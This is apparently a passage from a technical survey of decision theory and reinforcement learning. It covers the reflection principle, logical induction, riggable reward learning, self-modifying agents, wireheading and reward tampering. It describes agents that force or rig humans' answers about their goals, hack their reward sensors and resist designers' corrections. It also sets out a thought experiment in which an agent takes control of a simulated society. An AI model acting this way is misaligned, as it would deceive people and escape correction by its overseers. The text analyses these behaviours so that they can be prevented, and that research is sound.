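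Softmax agents change more gradually, since the probability of each action rises smoothly with its estimated value. In simulations, they reliably reached 2/3 as long as the randomness in their choices declined slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which they proved that a softmax agent almost surely never converges. The only ratifiable policy is to choose all three actions equally often, and whenever the agent gets close to this policy, its updates push it away. They suspect, but have not proved, that the same is true of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, if the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. In five simulated runs of this game, ε-greedy agents kept cycling between the three moves, and each cycle took longer than the last.

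An agent could avoid the trap in Newcomb's problem by assigning values to whole policies. Taking one box with probability q earns 5 + 5q on average, which is highest when q is 1. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that judges each policy by its worst expected result over a set of hypotheses. This agent chose the best policy in Newcomb's problem. So far the method covers only problems with a single state, and the agent starts with a model of the type of environment it is in.

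However, it is not always desirable for an agent to consider all of its influence. The same reasoning that earns 10 in Newcomb's problem would lead the newspaper to announce that a bank run is certain. Demski observed that researchers who want agents to take one box are trying to remove limits on which influences an agent considers, while those who want agents not to manipulate people are trying to add them.

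## When today's estimate should equal the expected later one

Suppose a forecaster, who has no influence on the weather, puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 50% today and will see a new weather map tomorrow. She thinks there is a 40% chance that the map will raise her forecast to 80% and a 60% chance that it will lower it to 30%. Her expected forecast for tomorrow is therefore 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5, the same as today's. If she had said 40% today with the same expectations about tomorrow, she would have expected her forecast to rise by ten percentage points, and she would have had no reason to wait for the map before raising it.

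In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a general requirement of this kind, the reflection principle. Write P₀ for a person's present probabilities and P₁ for her later ones. For any claim A and any number r that she might later assign to it,

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

In words, on the supposition that she will later believe A to degree r, she should believe it to degree r now. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) shows how the rule about averages follows. By the law of total probability, her present belief in A is a sum over the later beliefs q₁, q₂, … that she might come to have:

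P₀(A) = Σ P₀(A | P₁(A) = qᵢ) × P₀(P₁(A) = qᵢ)

Reflection replaces the first factor in each term with qᵢ, so the sum becomes her expected later belief. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) notes that the beliefs of anyone who updates by Bayes' rule form a martingale, and uses this property to argue for the rule.

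### The betting argument

Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person considers individually fair but that together guarantee her a loss. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that tomorrow she will give rain a probability of 80%. Conditional on her doing so, however, the probability she gives rain today is only 60%.

A bookmaker who knows this pays her 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and they agree to cancel the sale unless her forecast tomorrow is 80%. They also make a side bet: he pays her 10 cents if tomorrow's forecast is 80%, and she pays him 10 cents if it is not. If the forecast is 80%, he sells the ticket back to her for 80 cents, so he gains 20 cents on the ticket and loses 10 on the side bet. Otherwise they cancel the sale and he wins the side bet. She loses 10 cents in both cases, whether or not it rains.

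### When a later self does not deserve trust

According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, most philosophers nevertheless find the principle implausible. Briggs (2009) sorts the counterexamples into six types in *Distorted Reflection*. The best known is David Christensen's, about an imaginary drug called LSQ that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. A woman who is certain she will take LSQ tomorrow is certain she will then be 99% sure she can fly, so under Reflection she should already be 99% sure today.

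Forgetting causes similar trouble. In an example by William Talbott, someone is eating spaghetti and expects to forget it. Later she will know only that she has spaghetti on one evening in ten, so she will put the chance that she had it tonight at 10%. She should not believe that now, while she is eating it. The same trouble can arise without forgetting, as in Frank Arntzenius's example of a traveller to Shangri-la. Monks toss a coin to decide whether she goes by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories of the journey with memories of mountains. She is now on the mountain path, so her memories will be genuine, but on arrival she will have no way to know this and will put the chance that she came by the mountains at one half.

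A bookmaker could profit from the woman who will take LSQ by buying a ticket from her today for almost nothing that pays $1 if she can fly, then selling it back to her tomorrow for 99 cents. But believing today that she can fly would not protect her, because she would then pay 99 cents for the same ticket a day sooner.

Christensen concluded that bets made at different times do not reveal a fault, because a person who believes something on Monday and its opposite on Tuesday is no more inconsistent than two people who disagree. Briggs objects that this goes too far, since nobody could plan or draw inferences without some consistency over time. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, also rejected the betting argument, but held that it can be irrational to bring about a change of belief that violates Reflection. On this view, the woman may be making a mistake by taking the drug, but not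 by expecting the effect it will have.

Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock defend Reflection as a description of a mildly idealised person, "Rational Joe". Joe sometimes misjudges evidence, but he expects to overrate it as much as he underrates it, so his expected later belief still matches his present one. Briggs replies that most people know of faults in themselves that do not cancel out, and that admitting this can hardly be a mistake.

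Briggs's own solution is to state the conditions under which Reflection holds. The person must be certain that whatever she comes to accept as evidence will be true, and that she will respond to it by conditioning, which means adopting the probabilities she now has on the supposition of that evidence. Given some idealising assumptions, such as perfect knowledge of her own present beliefs, Reflection then follows from the laws of probability. When the conditions fail, she should subtract D, the amount by which she expects the later belief to be too high:

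P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D

In an example adapted from Maher, Persi the magician will report the result of a fair coin toss, and he is so persuasive that his listener will be certain of whatever he says. Today she is only 90% sure that he knows the result. If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he has guessed correctly. So, supposing that she will later be certain of heads, she should now give it a probability of 0.95, which makes D 0.05. For LSQ, if the woman now puts her chance of being able to fly at 0.001, D is 0.989, which cancels the drug's whole effect and leaves her belief unchanged.

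The formula is always true, but the agent must still judge how far to trust her later self, and D expresses that judgement. Briggs's hardest case depends on it. A scientist in a small town believes she has made a great discovery, but she knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt theirs, with good reason, within three months. Luc Bovens used a similar case against Reflection, and expecting evidence against a hypothesis does seem different from having it. Briggs sides with Reflection, arguing that if the scientist really expects the later evidence to be sound and expects to respond to it properly, she should lower her confidence now.

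Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. Someone is incoherent if she plans to update in a way that contradicts her own conditional probabilities, whereas someone who violates Reflection only suspects that she will update that way, and she may be right. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* argues that Briggs's test for telling the two apart sets the bar for coherence too high and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt.

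Van Fraassen (1995) compared his critics' examples to the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the sirens' song would cloud his judgement, and gave a new defence that did not rely on betting. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* examines a weaker principle from this later work, which only requires a present belief to lie between the lowest and highest beliefs the person might later have. This weaker principle holds for anyone who forgets nothing and always knows what time it is. The spaghetti eater fails the first condition, and her earlier self knows more than her later one. Spohn's *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* therefore adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting and other changes for the worse.

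### The same test for value estimates

True values meet a similar condition, because the Bellman equation makes their TD error average zero in every state. In the A-split example, the errors of +1/2 and −1/2 on leaving A cancel. If the table had A at 0.4 instead of 1/2, the errors would be +0.6 and −0.4, averaging +0.1. Anyone who could predict that average would know the estimate for A was too low.

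An estimate can change predictably without being wrong. The can-collecting robot's estimate falls from 2.8 in the hallway to 2 in the office on every run. Both figures are correct, because the robot has picked up a can on the way and the remaining reward is one step closer. Only a predictable TD error indicates a mistake, and gradient TD methods correct the predictable part of that error.

The absence of a predictable error proves much less, because estimates can agree with one another and still be wrong. A forecaster who was certain to say 50% every day, whatever the maps showed, could satisfy Reflection without learning anything.

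A TD learner also uses its later estimate without correcting it, even when that estimate has a known bias. In the example with ten worthless actions, a learner that followed Briggs's formula would subtract the maximisation bias of 1.54 from the highest next estimate before using it.

### Trusting a later self that has thought for longer

People also change their minds by thinking, without new evidence. Someone who has not worked out the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably put the chance that it is a 7 at 10%, then calculate the digit and become certain. Standard probability theory does not allow for this. If one statement logically implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first, so a perfect Bayesian is already certain of every digit.

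In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues constructed an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them daily, while a slower process produces proofs. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Their criterion for good reasoning is that no trader using a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. They call any reasoner that meets this criterion a logical inductor.

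If an inductor's prices for some family of statements were predictably going to rise, a trader could buy now and sell later. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such patterns disappear in the long run. For a statement φ and a suitable later day,

P_now(φ) ≈ E_now[P_later(φ)]

where the gap shrinks towards zero as the inductor runs. This is the rule about averages again, now for a reasoner that is still working out what follows from what it knows.

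*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains why the rule does not amount to trust. The rule excludes only an expected error in a particular direction. Suppose a reasoner gives φ a probability of 0.5 and expects to give it either 0.9 or 0.1 later, with equal chances. The average of the later values is 0.5, so the reasoner satisfies the rule. But it might also think that φ is false whenever its later probability is 0.9 and true whenever that probability is 0.1, and so expect its later self to be misled every time.

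Garrabrant and colleagues rule this out with a second theorem, which is roughly

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

again with an error that vanishes in the long run. If an inductor that now considers φ unlikely supposes that it will later be more than 95% sure of φ, then on that supposition it gives φ a probability of at least about 0.95.

An exact version of this theorem would be false. Let φ be the statement "my later probability for φ will be below 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, φ is false, so a reasoner that supposed this should give φ a probability of 0. φ has no stable probability, like the forecast that retraining moved back and forth between 0 and 1. If a logical inductor is given a series of such statements, each about its probability on a particular day, its probabilities on those days approach 0.5 so closely that no fast trader can determine which side of 0.5 they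 are on.

To avoid the paradox, Garrabrant and colleagues replace the sharp condition "above p" with one that takes effect gradually near p. Given that its later probability for φ will be exactly 0.5, the inductor gives φ a probability near 0. Given that its later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives φ about 0.5. It can therefore trust its later probabilities in general while still predicting that it will mishandle a paradox.

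The guarantees are of little practical use. They hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and they apply to infinite sequences of statements, so they guarantee nothing about a single statement on a particular day. The algorithm is very inefficient and does not make decisions, even about what to think about next. The theorems also assume that the later self is the same algorithm, still running as designed, so they give an inductor no reason to trust a later self that someone has reprogrammed, which would be the equivalent of LSQ.

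### Learning what to value

The weather settles whether a forecast was right. For an agent that is learning what to pursue, it depends on the design whether anything outside the agent settles the matter. Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, proposed an agent that is uncertain about its utility function, the function that scores each possible history of actions and observations. The agent considers several candidates and revises their probabilities as it goes along. It scores a history h by the probabilities that the candidates would have at the end of it:

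score(h) = Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

It then takes the action with the highest expected score.

The essay *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates why an agent should use later probabilities with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who is equally likely to be at home or at work. Delivery to the right place is worth 1, and finding out where the customer is subtracts 0.1. If the drone judged every plan by its present half-and-half mixture of the two goals, either delivery would score 0.5, and finding out first would only lower the score to 0.4. If it instead used the utility function it will have after finding out, checking first would be worth 0.9.

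The essay also notes that the score is a function of the history, so Dewey's agent in effect has a single fixed utility function. Whether that function rewards learning or manipulation depends on how P(U | h) responds to the agent's actions. With suitable probabilities, the agent cannot deliberately make one candidate utility function more likely. The risk arises when the updates come from people the agent can influence. The essay suggests imagining a magic button that rewrites human brains and checking whether the agent would expect a higher score from pressing it.

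### An agent that can choose the answer

Suppose an agent has two possible goals, which it considers equally likely. Serving the true goal is worth 1 if it is the first and 0.2 if it is the second, and serving the wrong goal is worth 0. The agent can ask a person which goal is true. It can also force the person to answer "first goal", or secretly swap the two answers, so that it hears "first" when the truth is "second" and vice versa. It then believes whatever it hears.

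| Plan | Score by the later verdict | Value by present beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the first goal without asking | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Force the answer "first goal" | 1 | 0.5 |
| Swap the answers | 0.6 | 0 |

Asking honestly gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is better than guessing. An agent that judges plans by its later verdict will force the answer, because it will then be certain that it is serving the true goal. By its present beliefs, it has learned nothing, and it still has a one in two chance of serving the wrong goal. Judging by present beliefs does not make the agent unwilling to learn, since it then prefers to ask. (An agent that already knows its utility function and considers changing it faces a different choice.)

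Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, analysed when this kind of temptation arises and described an "indifferent" agent that is free of it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, gave general definitions. They call a learning process unriggable if the agent's expected later reward function, averaged over everything it might conclude, is the same whatever policy it follows, and riggable otherwise. The process in the example is riggable because the expected later probability of the first goal is 0.5 if the agent asks honestly and 1 if it forces the answer. In an unriggable process, the expected reward function is a martingale, as beliefs are under Reflection, and no action can push it in a chosen direction.

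Their stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable. Here the environment, μ, determines the probability of each reward function R, and the agent's history h matters only as evidence about the environment:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. If the agent could only ask honestly or swap the answers, its expected later probability for the first goal would be 0.5 in both cases, so the process would be unriggable. Yet swapping makes the agent serve the wrong goal every time. Judged by its later estimate, both plans score 0.6, so the agent would swap if that were even slightly easier. A later estimate can therefore be right on average but wrong in every case, which is also the gap between the two theorems about logical inductors.

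Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with chess. A coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is normally for that colour to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal, so that it plays the same colour but aims for the other to win. The chance that its goal will be a win for white is one half either way. The agent reverses the goal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

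### What rigging costs

In the main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. Suppose instead that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The process is then unriggable, because the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But it is influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides which career is right. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child asks the mother to get the higher reward.

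Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has the same expected reward functions as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible environments is large enough. The two processes therefore lead to the same best behaviour, but the theorem does not make an influenceable process any safer in practice. For the parents who answer independently, the matching process has to assign strange reward functions to get the same averages. Where both parents would say "banker", the child's true reward function is one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's.

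A riggable process can even lead an agent to accept a certain loss by every candidate reward function. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career is right. The child who knows both answers still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father yields 1. Yet in this simple version every outcome is worth 10 by the banker's reward function and 1 by the doctor's, before any penalty, so asking the mother is worse by both. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss, and that any riggable process would lead to one after some relabelling of the candidates.

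These effects appeared in Q-learning agents trained on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each step cost 0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother and back before taking the money. It earned 9.5, although going straight to the money would have earned 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent took the money without asking, because until it asked, it gave each career a probability of one half and so expected 4.9 from the money. Under the doctor's reward function, taking the money earned −0.1, while taking the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

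### Learning what the answer would have been

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now can write a reward function and put it there itself. If the agent is instead told to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on, doing this does not help, because what it writes is not evidence about what the envelope would have contained.

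In the grid, they fixed a default policy of walking to the mother, so the correct career became whatever she would have said. The resulting agent earned 9.9 and 0.9 in the two cases above, the better figure in each. When the parents' answers were independent, it asked the mother and earned 5.0. The ordinary agent asked the father, who was closer, and expected 5.2 but earned 2.45 when judged by the mother's answer. This last comparison depends on the default, since a default of asking the father would have made his answer the correct one. The agent that avoided asking is stronger evidence, because both parents would have told it the same thing.

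The method also requires the designers to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so if designers protect the process from the agent, people may also lose the chance to correct it.

People's preferences may also change while the agent is learning them, in which case there is no single set of preferences to learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines influence here by comparing what happens under each policy with what would happen if the agent did nothing. The paper calls a person's reward function uninfluenceable if it would change in the same way whatever the agent did. The agent has an incentive to influence a person towards a particular reward function if that function is the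 most likely final one under every optimal policy but would not be if the agent did nothing.

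## When an agent gains by changing its later evaluations

An agent that is still learning what to value can have good reason to trust its later evaluations, as long as it cannot manipulate the process that produces them. If it already knows what it values, it does not need those evaluations, but it may be able to replace its goal with one that is easier to satisfy. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface, with a utility function that rewards winning. Because of a bug, the agent can also type a command that replaces this function with one that returns 1 whatever happens on the board. Whether it types the command depends on which utility function it uses to judge the result and whether it predicts how it will play afterwards.

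### Three ways to judge the same change

Let h be the history so far and h′ the history one step later. The agent's action a may change the agent itself. Its utility function is u before the action and u′ after it, and its policy is π before and π′ after. All utilities lie between 0 and 1. V(h′, π) is the value of following π from h′ onward.

A hedonistic agent judges each future situation by the utility function it will hold at that point:

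Q(h, a) = E[u′(h′) + γV(h′, π)]

An ignorant agent uses its present utility function throughout and assumes that its present policy will stay in charge:

Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π)]

A realistic agent also uses its present utility function throughout, but it expects the altered policy to choose the later actions:

Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π′)]

Suppose the chess agent plays one game per step, a win is worth 1, and γ is 0.9. It wins 60% of its games, but would win only 10% if it no longer cared about the result. The command takes effect after the current game.

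| Value function | Keep the goal | Replace the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command because it expects to be fully satisfied at every later step. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it expects to go on playing as well as before. The realistic agent refuses because it expects that, if it typed the command, it would get 0.6 from the current game and only 0.9 from all the later ones, which it would play badly.

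In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives a human example of realistic evaluation. He avoids methamphetamine because he predicts it would make him stop caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about both now. A hedonistic evaluation would count only how satisfied he expected to be as an addict.

### Why a realistic agent keeps its goal

Everitt and colleagues proved that, for a hedonistic agent, always switching to the utility function that returns 1 is an optimal policy in any environment, because it achieves the maximum possible value, 1/(1 − γ). They also proved that, for an ignorant agent, two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent have the same value, so an optimal policy may include any modification, even one that wrecks the agent's hardware.

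The theorem about realistic agents shows that, under certain assumptions, every policy the agent later adopts will choose actions that are just as good, by the original utility function, as the ones its first policy would have chosen. The first policy must be optimal by the realistic value function. The agent must know what each modification would do and give every possible observation a positive probability. Its beliefs and utility function may depend on what it does in the world, but must not depend on the modifications themselves.

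The proof begins with the assumption that the agent hands control to a policy that would act worse after some observation. Because that observation has positive probability, handing over control has a lower expected value than keeping the old policy, so an optimal agent would not do it. The same argument applies to every later policy.

The agent can still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster, and its designers do not have to penalize self-modification. This result supports Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals because a future self with the same goal is more likely to achieve it. But Everitt and colleagues show that the argument fails for agents that judge the future by their later goals or do not foresee the effects of changing their goals.

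Preserving a goal is desirable only if the goal is right. A realistic agent with a badly specified utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If its designers meant it to revise its utility function as it learned, it would prefer to modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove its own random exploration, because exploring usually lowers the return it expects under its current beliefs.

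### Changing the inputs instead

The theorem covers changes to the agent but not to what it observes. The chess agent's utility function reads a reward from the interface. A realistic agent would leave that function alone but might still hack the chess program to always report a win, because the result would score highly under its present utility function.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Suppose an agent that maximises observed reward thinks the box exists with probability P and expects an average reward of r without using it. Using the box is worth at least P, because it gives a reward of 1 if it exists. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If r is 0.6, this threshold is 71%.

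Ring and Orseau then let the environment damage the agent's code. An agent with a working delusion box gets full reward as long as its code is intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Their argument covers a simple case in which the agent's program is either the original or a replacement that earns nothing. An agent that seeks knowledge would avoid using the box constantly, because the box hides the outside world from it.

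Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, tested approximations of AIXI on simulated grids. One kind of tile replaced the agent's reward function with one that gave the maximum reward everywhere. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to these tiles. Majha and colleagues had designed these agents to maximise predicted reward, so the result shows that a planner can find this way to increase its reward, but not that agents of other designs would do the same.

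*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes a rule that removes an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward signal, without requiring designers to list the forbidden actions. The agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. It can therefore predict the reward in a given state either from its model of its sensors or from its beliefs about the utility function. The rule allows only actions after which the two predictions agree. For example, suppose the agent can't tell whether a chess position is winning, so its beliefs about utility give a reward of 1 a probability of one half. If it hacked its sensor to report 1, its sensor model would give that reward a probability of 1, so the rule forbids the hack.

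Under this rule, the agent's expected later belief about the utility function equals its present belief, as in the reflection principle, so the agent cannot gain by steering the evidence. Without the rule, its value function is identical to that of an ordinary reward maximiser. Everitt and Hutter prove this for an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. They leave open how to choose beliefs about utility that reliably match the sensor model when nobody has tampered with the sensors.

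### A learner that reads its altered estimates

The choice between present and altered evaluations also arises for a TD learner, even though its table contains estimates of return rather than a goal. Suppose the can-collecting robot can go from the hallway to a storeroom, where it picks up one can for a reward of 1 and the run ends. The table correctly values the storeroom at 1, but on the way the robot brushes against a panel that overwrites this entry with 10. The move itself gives no reward, and γ is 0.9.

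With the old table, the target for the move is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is its true value. Using the altered table raises the target to 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which credits the robot for the tampering. Going to the office is worth 2.8, so the robot should prefer the office if it uses the old table and the storeroom if it uses the altered one.

An ordinary TD learner computes the target after the move, from the table's contents at that point, so it uses 9, as the hedonistic agent does. But it does not plan to tamper, because it gives the move credit only after making it. A robot that never touches the panel therefore never learns to touch it.

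Later rewards correct the mistake if the panel works only once. Suppose the step size is 0.5 and the move's estimate starts at 0.9. The first trip raises it to 4.95. The reward from the can then lowers the storeroom's entry from 10 to 5.5, and further trips lower it to 3.25, 2.13 and so on. After five trips in total, the move's estimate is about 2.2, and the robot prefers the office again.

If the panel overwrites the entry on every trip, it restores the entry to 10 before the robot next computes the target, undoing the correction the can made at the end of the previous run. The move's estimate therefore converges to 9, and the robot keeps choosing a move worth 0.9 over one worth 2.8.

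A Monte Carlo target would always be 0.9, because it uses only the actual rewards. A target network would also give 0.9 if the panel could not change the copy, but only until the next refresh, which would copy any error in the main table. Neither method helps if the panel also changes the counter that issues the rewards.

The robot also can't solve the problem by always trusting its old estimates. If it had learned from experience that the storeroom now held ten cans, 10 would be the better estimate, and bootstrapping works by passing on such improvements. The TD update treats both changes alike because it uses only the number in the table, not the reason the number changed.

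An action can also change the agent's later policy without changing its estimates. Q-learning ignores such a change and Sarsa accounts for it, as with the warehouse robot whose operator called it indoors. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a corrective reward that makes Sarsa learn as if the agent were still following the old policy. If the old policy would next have taken an action worth 1 and the new one takes an action worth 0, the correction is 0.9 × (1 − 0).

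*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) shows that whether a learner is on-policy does not reliably predict whether it accounts for such changes. Earlier experiments had suggested that on-policy learners account for them and off-policy learners ignore them. But when something else can override the agent's actions, Sarsa can be extended in more than one way, and one of these extensions behaves like Q-learning even though it is on-policy.

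### Using the present reward function to judge the future

To build an agent that plans ahead without tampering with its evaluations, a designer can have it judge predicted futures by its present evaluation. Suppose a box inside the agent computes utility. A reward-maximising agent predicts what the box will output and tries to maximise it, so replacing the box with one that always outputs 1 is a good plan. Dewey's observation-utility agent instead feeds each predicted future into its current box and chooses the future that scores highest. A future in which it has replaced the box doesn't score higher for that reason, because the current box computes the score.

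In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) study an equivalent design, which they call current-reward-function optimisation. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. Let Rₜ and Sₜ be the installed reward function and the state at time t. At time k, an ordinary agent maximises the expected sum of Rₜ(Sₜ) over future times, while an agent of this design maximises the expected sum of Rₖ(Sₜ). Its later actions may still conflict with its earlier ones, because if someone changes its reward function, it may undo the work it did under the old one.

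The design therefore has two versions. One, like the realistic agent, takes into account that its future reward functions will determine its later actions. The other, like the ignorant agent, plans as if its present reward function will determine all its later actions.

A small grid example shows the difference. An agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly starts out giving +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. Visiting the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the signs of the two rewards.

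- An ordinary reward maximiser sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.
- The version that foresees its later behaviour avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks.
- The version that ignores later changes neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

Ignoring the effects of a modification was a weakness in the chess example because the agent had no reason to avoid damaging its own goal. In the grid, ignoring those effects allows the user to correct the agent. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it.

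These results also assume that the reward function does not affect the world directly. If other agents could read it, for example, an agent might change its reward function to convince them that it would cooperate. The results further assume that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function the agent will have later. For the version that foresees its later behaviour, changes to the reward function must also carry no information about what will happen in the world. Otherwise the agent might change the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

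### An agent that is unsure of its own utility function

An observation-utility agent needs a utility function that it can apply to a predicted future. Demski considered an agent that has such a function but can't calculate its value for every future. Suppose the agent's goal is whatever an imaginary human society would choose after deliberating under ideal conditions. The agent can't simulate that society, so it has to estimate what the society would decide.

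Now suppose the agent concludes that the imaginary society would build a simulation of the real world containing an exact copy of the agent. Suppose also that the copy could break out and take control of the society's decisions. The copy reasons exactly as the agent does, so it will do whatever the agent decides to do in that position. If the agent decides that it would take control and make the society choose an easy goal, it can infer that its own goal is easy.

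Suppose the agent gives a 10% chance that the society would choose an easy goal, which the agent can fully satisfy for a value of 1, and a 90% chance that the society would choose a demanding goal, for which the agent can achieve a value of only 0.5. Leaving the society alone is then worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Deciding to take control is worth 1, because it makes the easy goal certain, so the agent has an incentive to do so. The agent is still using its present utility function, but the values of that function depend on its decision.

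Demski proposes that the agent ignore any influence its actions have on its estimate of its utility function, and act as if it could affect only the real world. In the example, the chance of the easy goal would stay at 10% whatever the agent decided, so taking control would be worth no more than 0.55. Designers would not have to rely on the society never building a copy.

This resembles causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, not what it is evidence for. The same policy does worse for the two robots choosing doors, which earn more if each treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. Demski's proposal avoids this conflict only if the agent can ignore the link to its goals while still using links to other things in the world. He warned that his picture of how these ideas fit together was too clean and probably wrong somewhere.

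That line is harder to draw when the goal is to satisfy a real person. Talking with her changes the world and may also change what she wants, and the agent has no separate copy of her values that it could use to judge both outcomes. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading, and calls the one that observation-utility agents solve the easy problem. Making the agent uncertain about the utility function, as Dewey suggested, does not obviously help, because someone still has to specify what should count as evidence about that function.

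### Small errors that grow through self-modification

The theorem about realistic agents assumes perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if the agent's first policy falls short of the best expected return by up to ε. They prove that by step t, the expected loss from that point on can be as large as

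min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The first term follows from discounting. A loss of δ that begins at step t equals γᵗ⁻¹δ when discounted to the first step. The agent's total loss, discounted the same way, is at most ε, so δ is at most ε/γᵗ⁻¹. The second term is there because no agent can lose more than the highest possible return.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the agent could be losing about 1 by step 23 and the full 10 by step 45. For example, it could work perfectly for 44 steps, handing control each time to a slightly different successor, and then become a policy that never does anything useful again. Discounted to the start, this loss is only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10 = 0.097, which is within the allowed error.

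An agent that cares only about its discounted return has lost almost nothing. But designers often add a discount because planning far ahead is too hard, not because they care less about later years, so the loss matters to them. Heavier discounting increases this loss because the agent gives even less weight to what its successors will do.

Other imperfections do not grow this way. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to ε at each step, its loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) at any time, or 0.2 when ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9. If its predictions are off by one percentage point, the corresponding bound is about 1.65. Such an agent keeps choosing what is best by its slightly mistaken standards, so it still rates a worse successor lower.

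Tětek and colleagues describe the worst case, and an agent with small errors need not deteriorate. Their model also leaves out people who could notice the decline and correct it. The contrast with agents that cannot modify themselves depends on how those agents' errors are defined. A fixed policy could also work for 44 steps and then stop, and it would be just as close to optimal at the start. Self-modification is worse only when compared with an agent whose errors stay below ε in every situation it reaches.

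### Whether training produces agents that want reward

Everitt, Filan and their colleagues warned that agents built around reinforcement learning risk being hedonistic. Alex Turner disputes this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He argues that training does not usually produce such an agent, because a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which may not have been about reward.

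Turner's example is an AI whose trainer presses a button each time the AI puts trash in a bin. Training strengthens its tendencies to notice trash, pick it up and carry it to the bin. If the AI later learns how the button works and considers pressing it, it can predict that doing so would reinforce button-pressing and lead it to put away less trash. It has come to care about trash, so it leaves the button alone. A realistic agent reasons the same way, so Turner's objection is compatible with the theorems. He disagrees about which kind of agent training is likely to produce.

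One reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects equally for anything that correlates with reward. If the goal in every training task is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects just as much as agents that seek reward. Another reply is that some algorithms provably converge to the policy with the most reward, which would include any tampering that increases reward. But those proofs require the agent to try every action in every state, and a real-world agent that did this would soon destroy itself. The robot example fits this answer because the TD update gave no credit for tampering until the robot had touched the panel.

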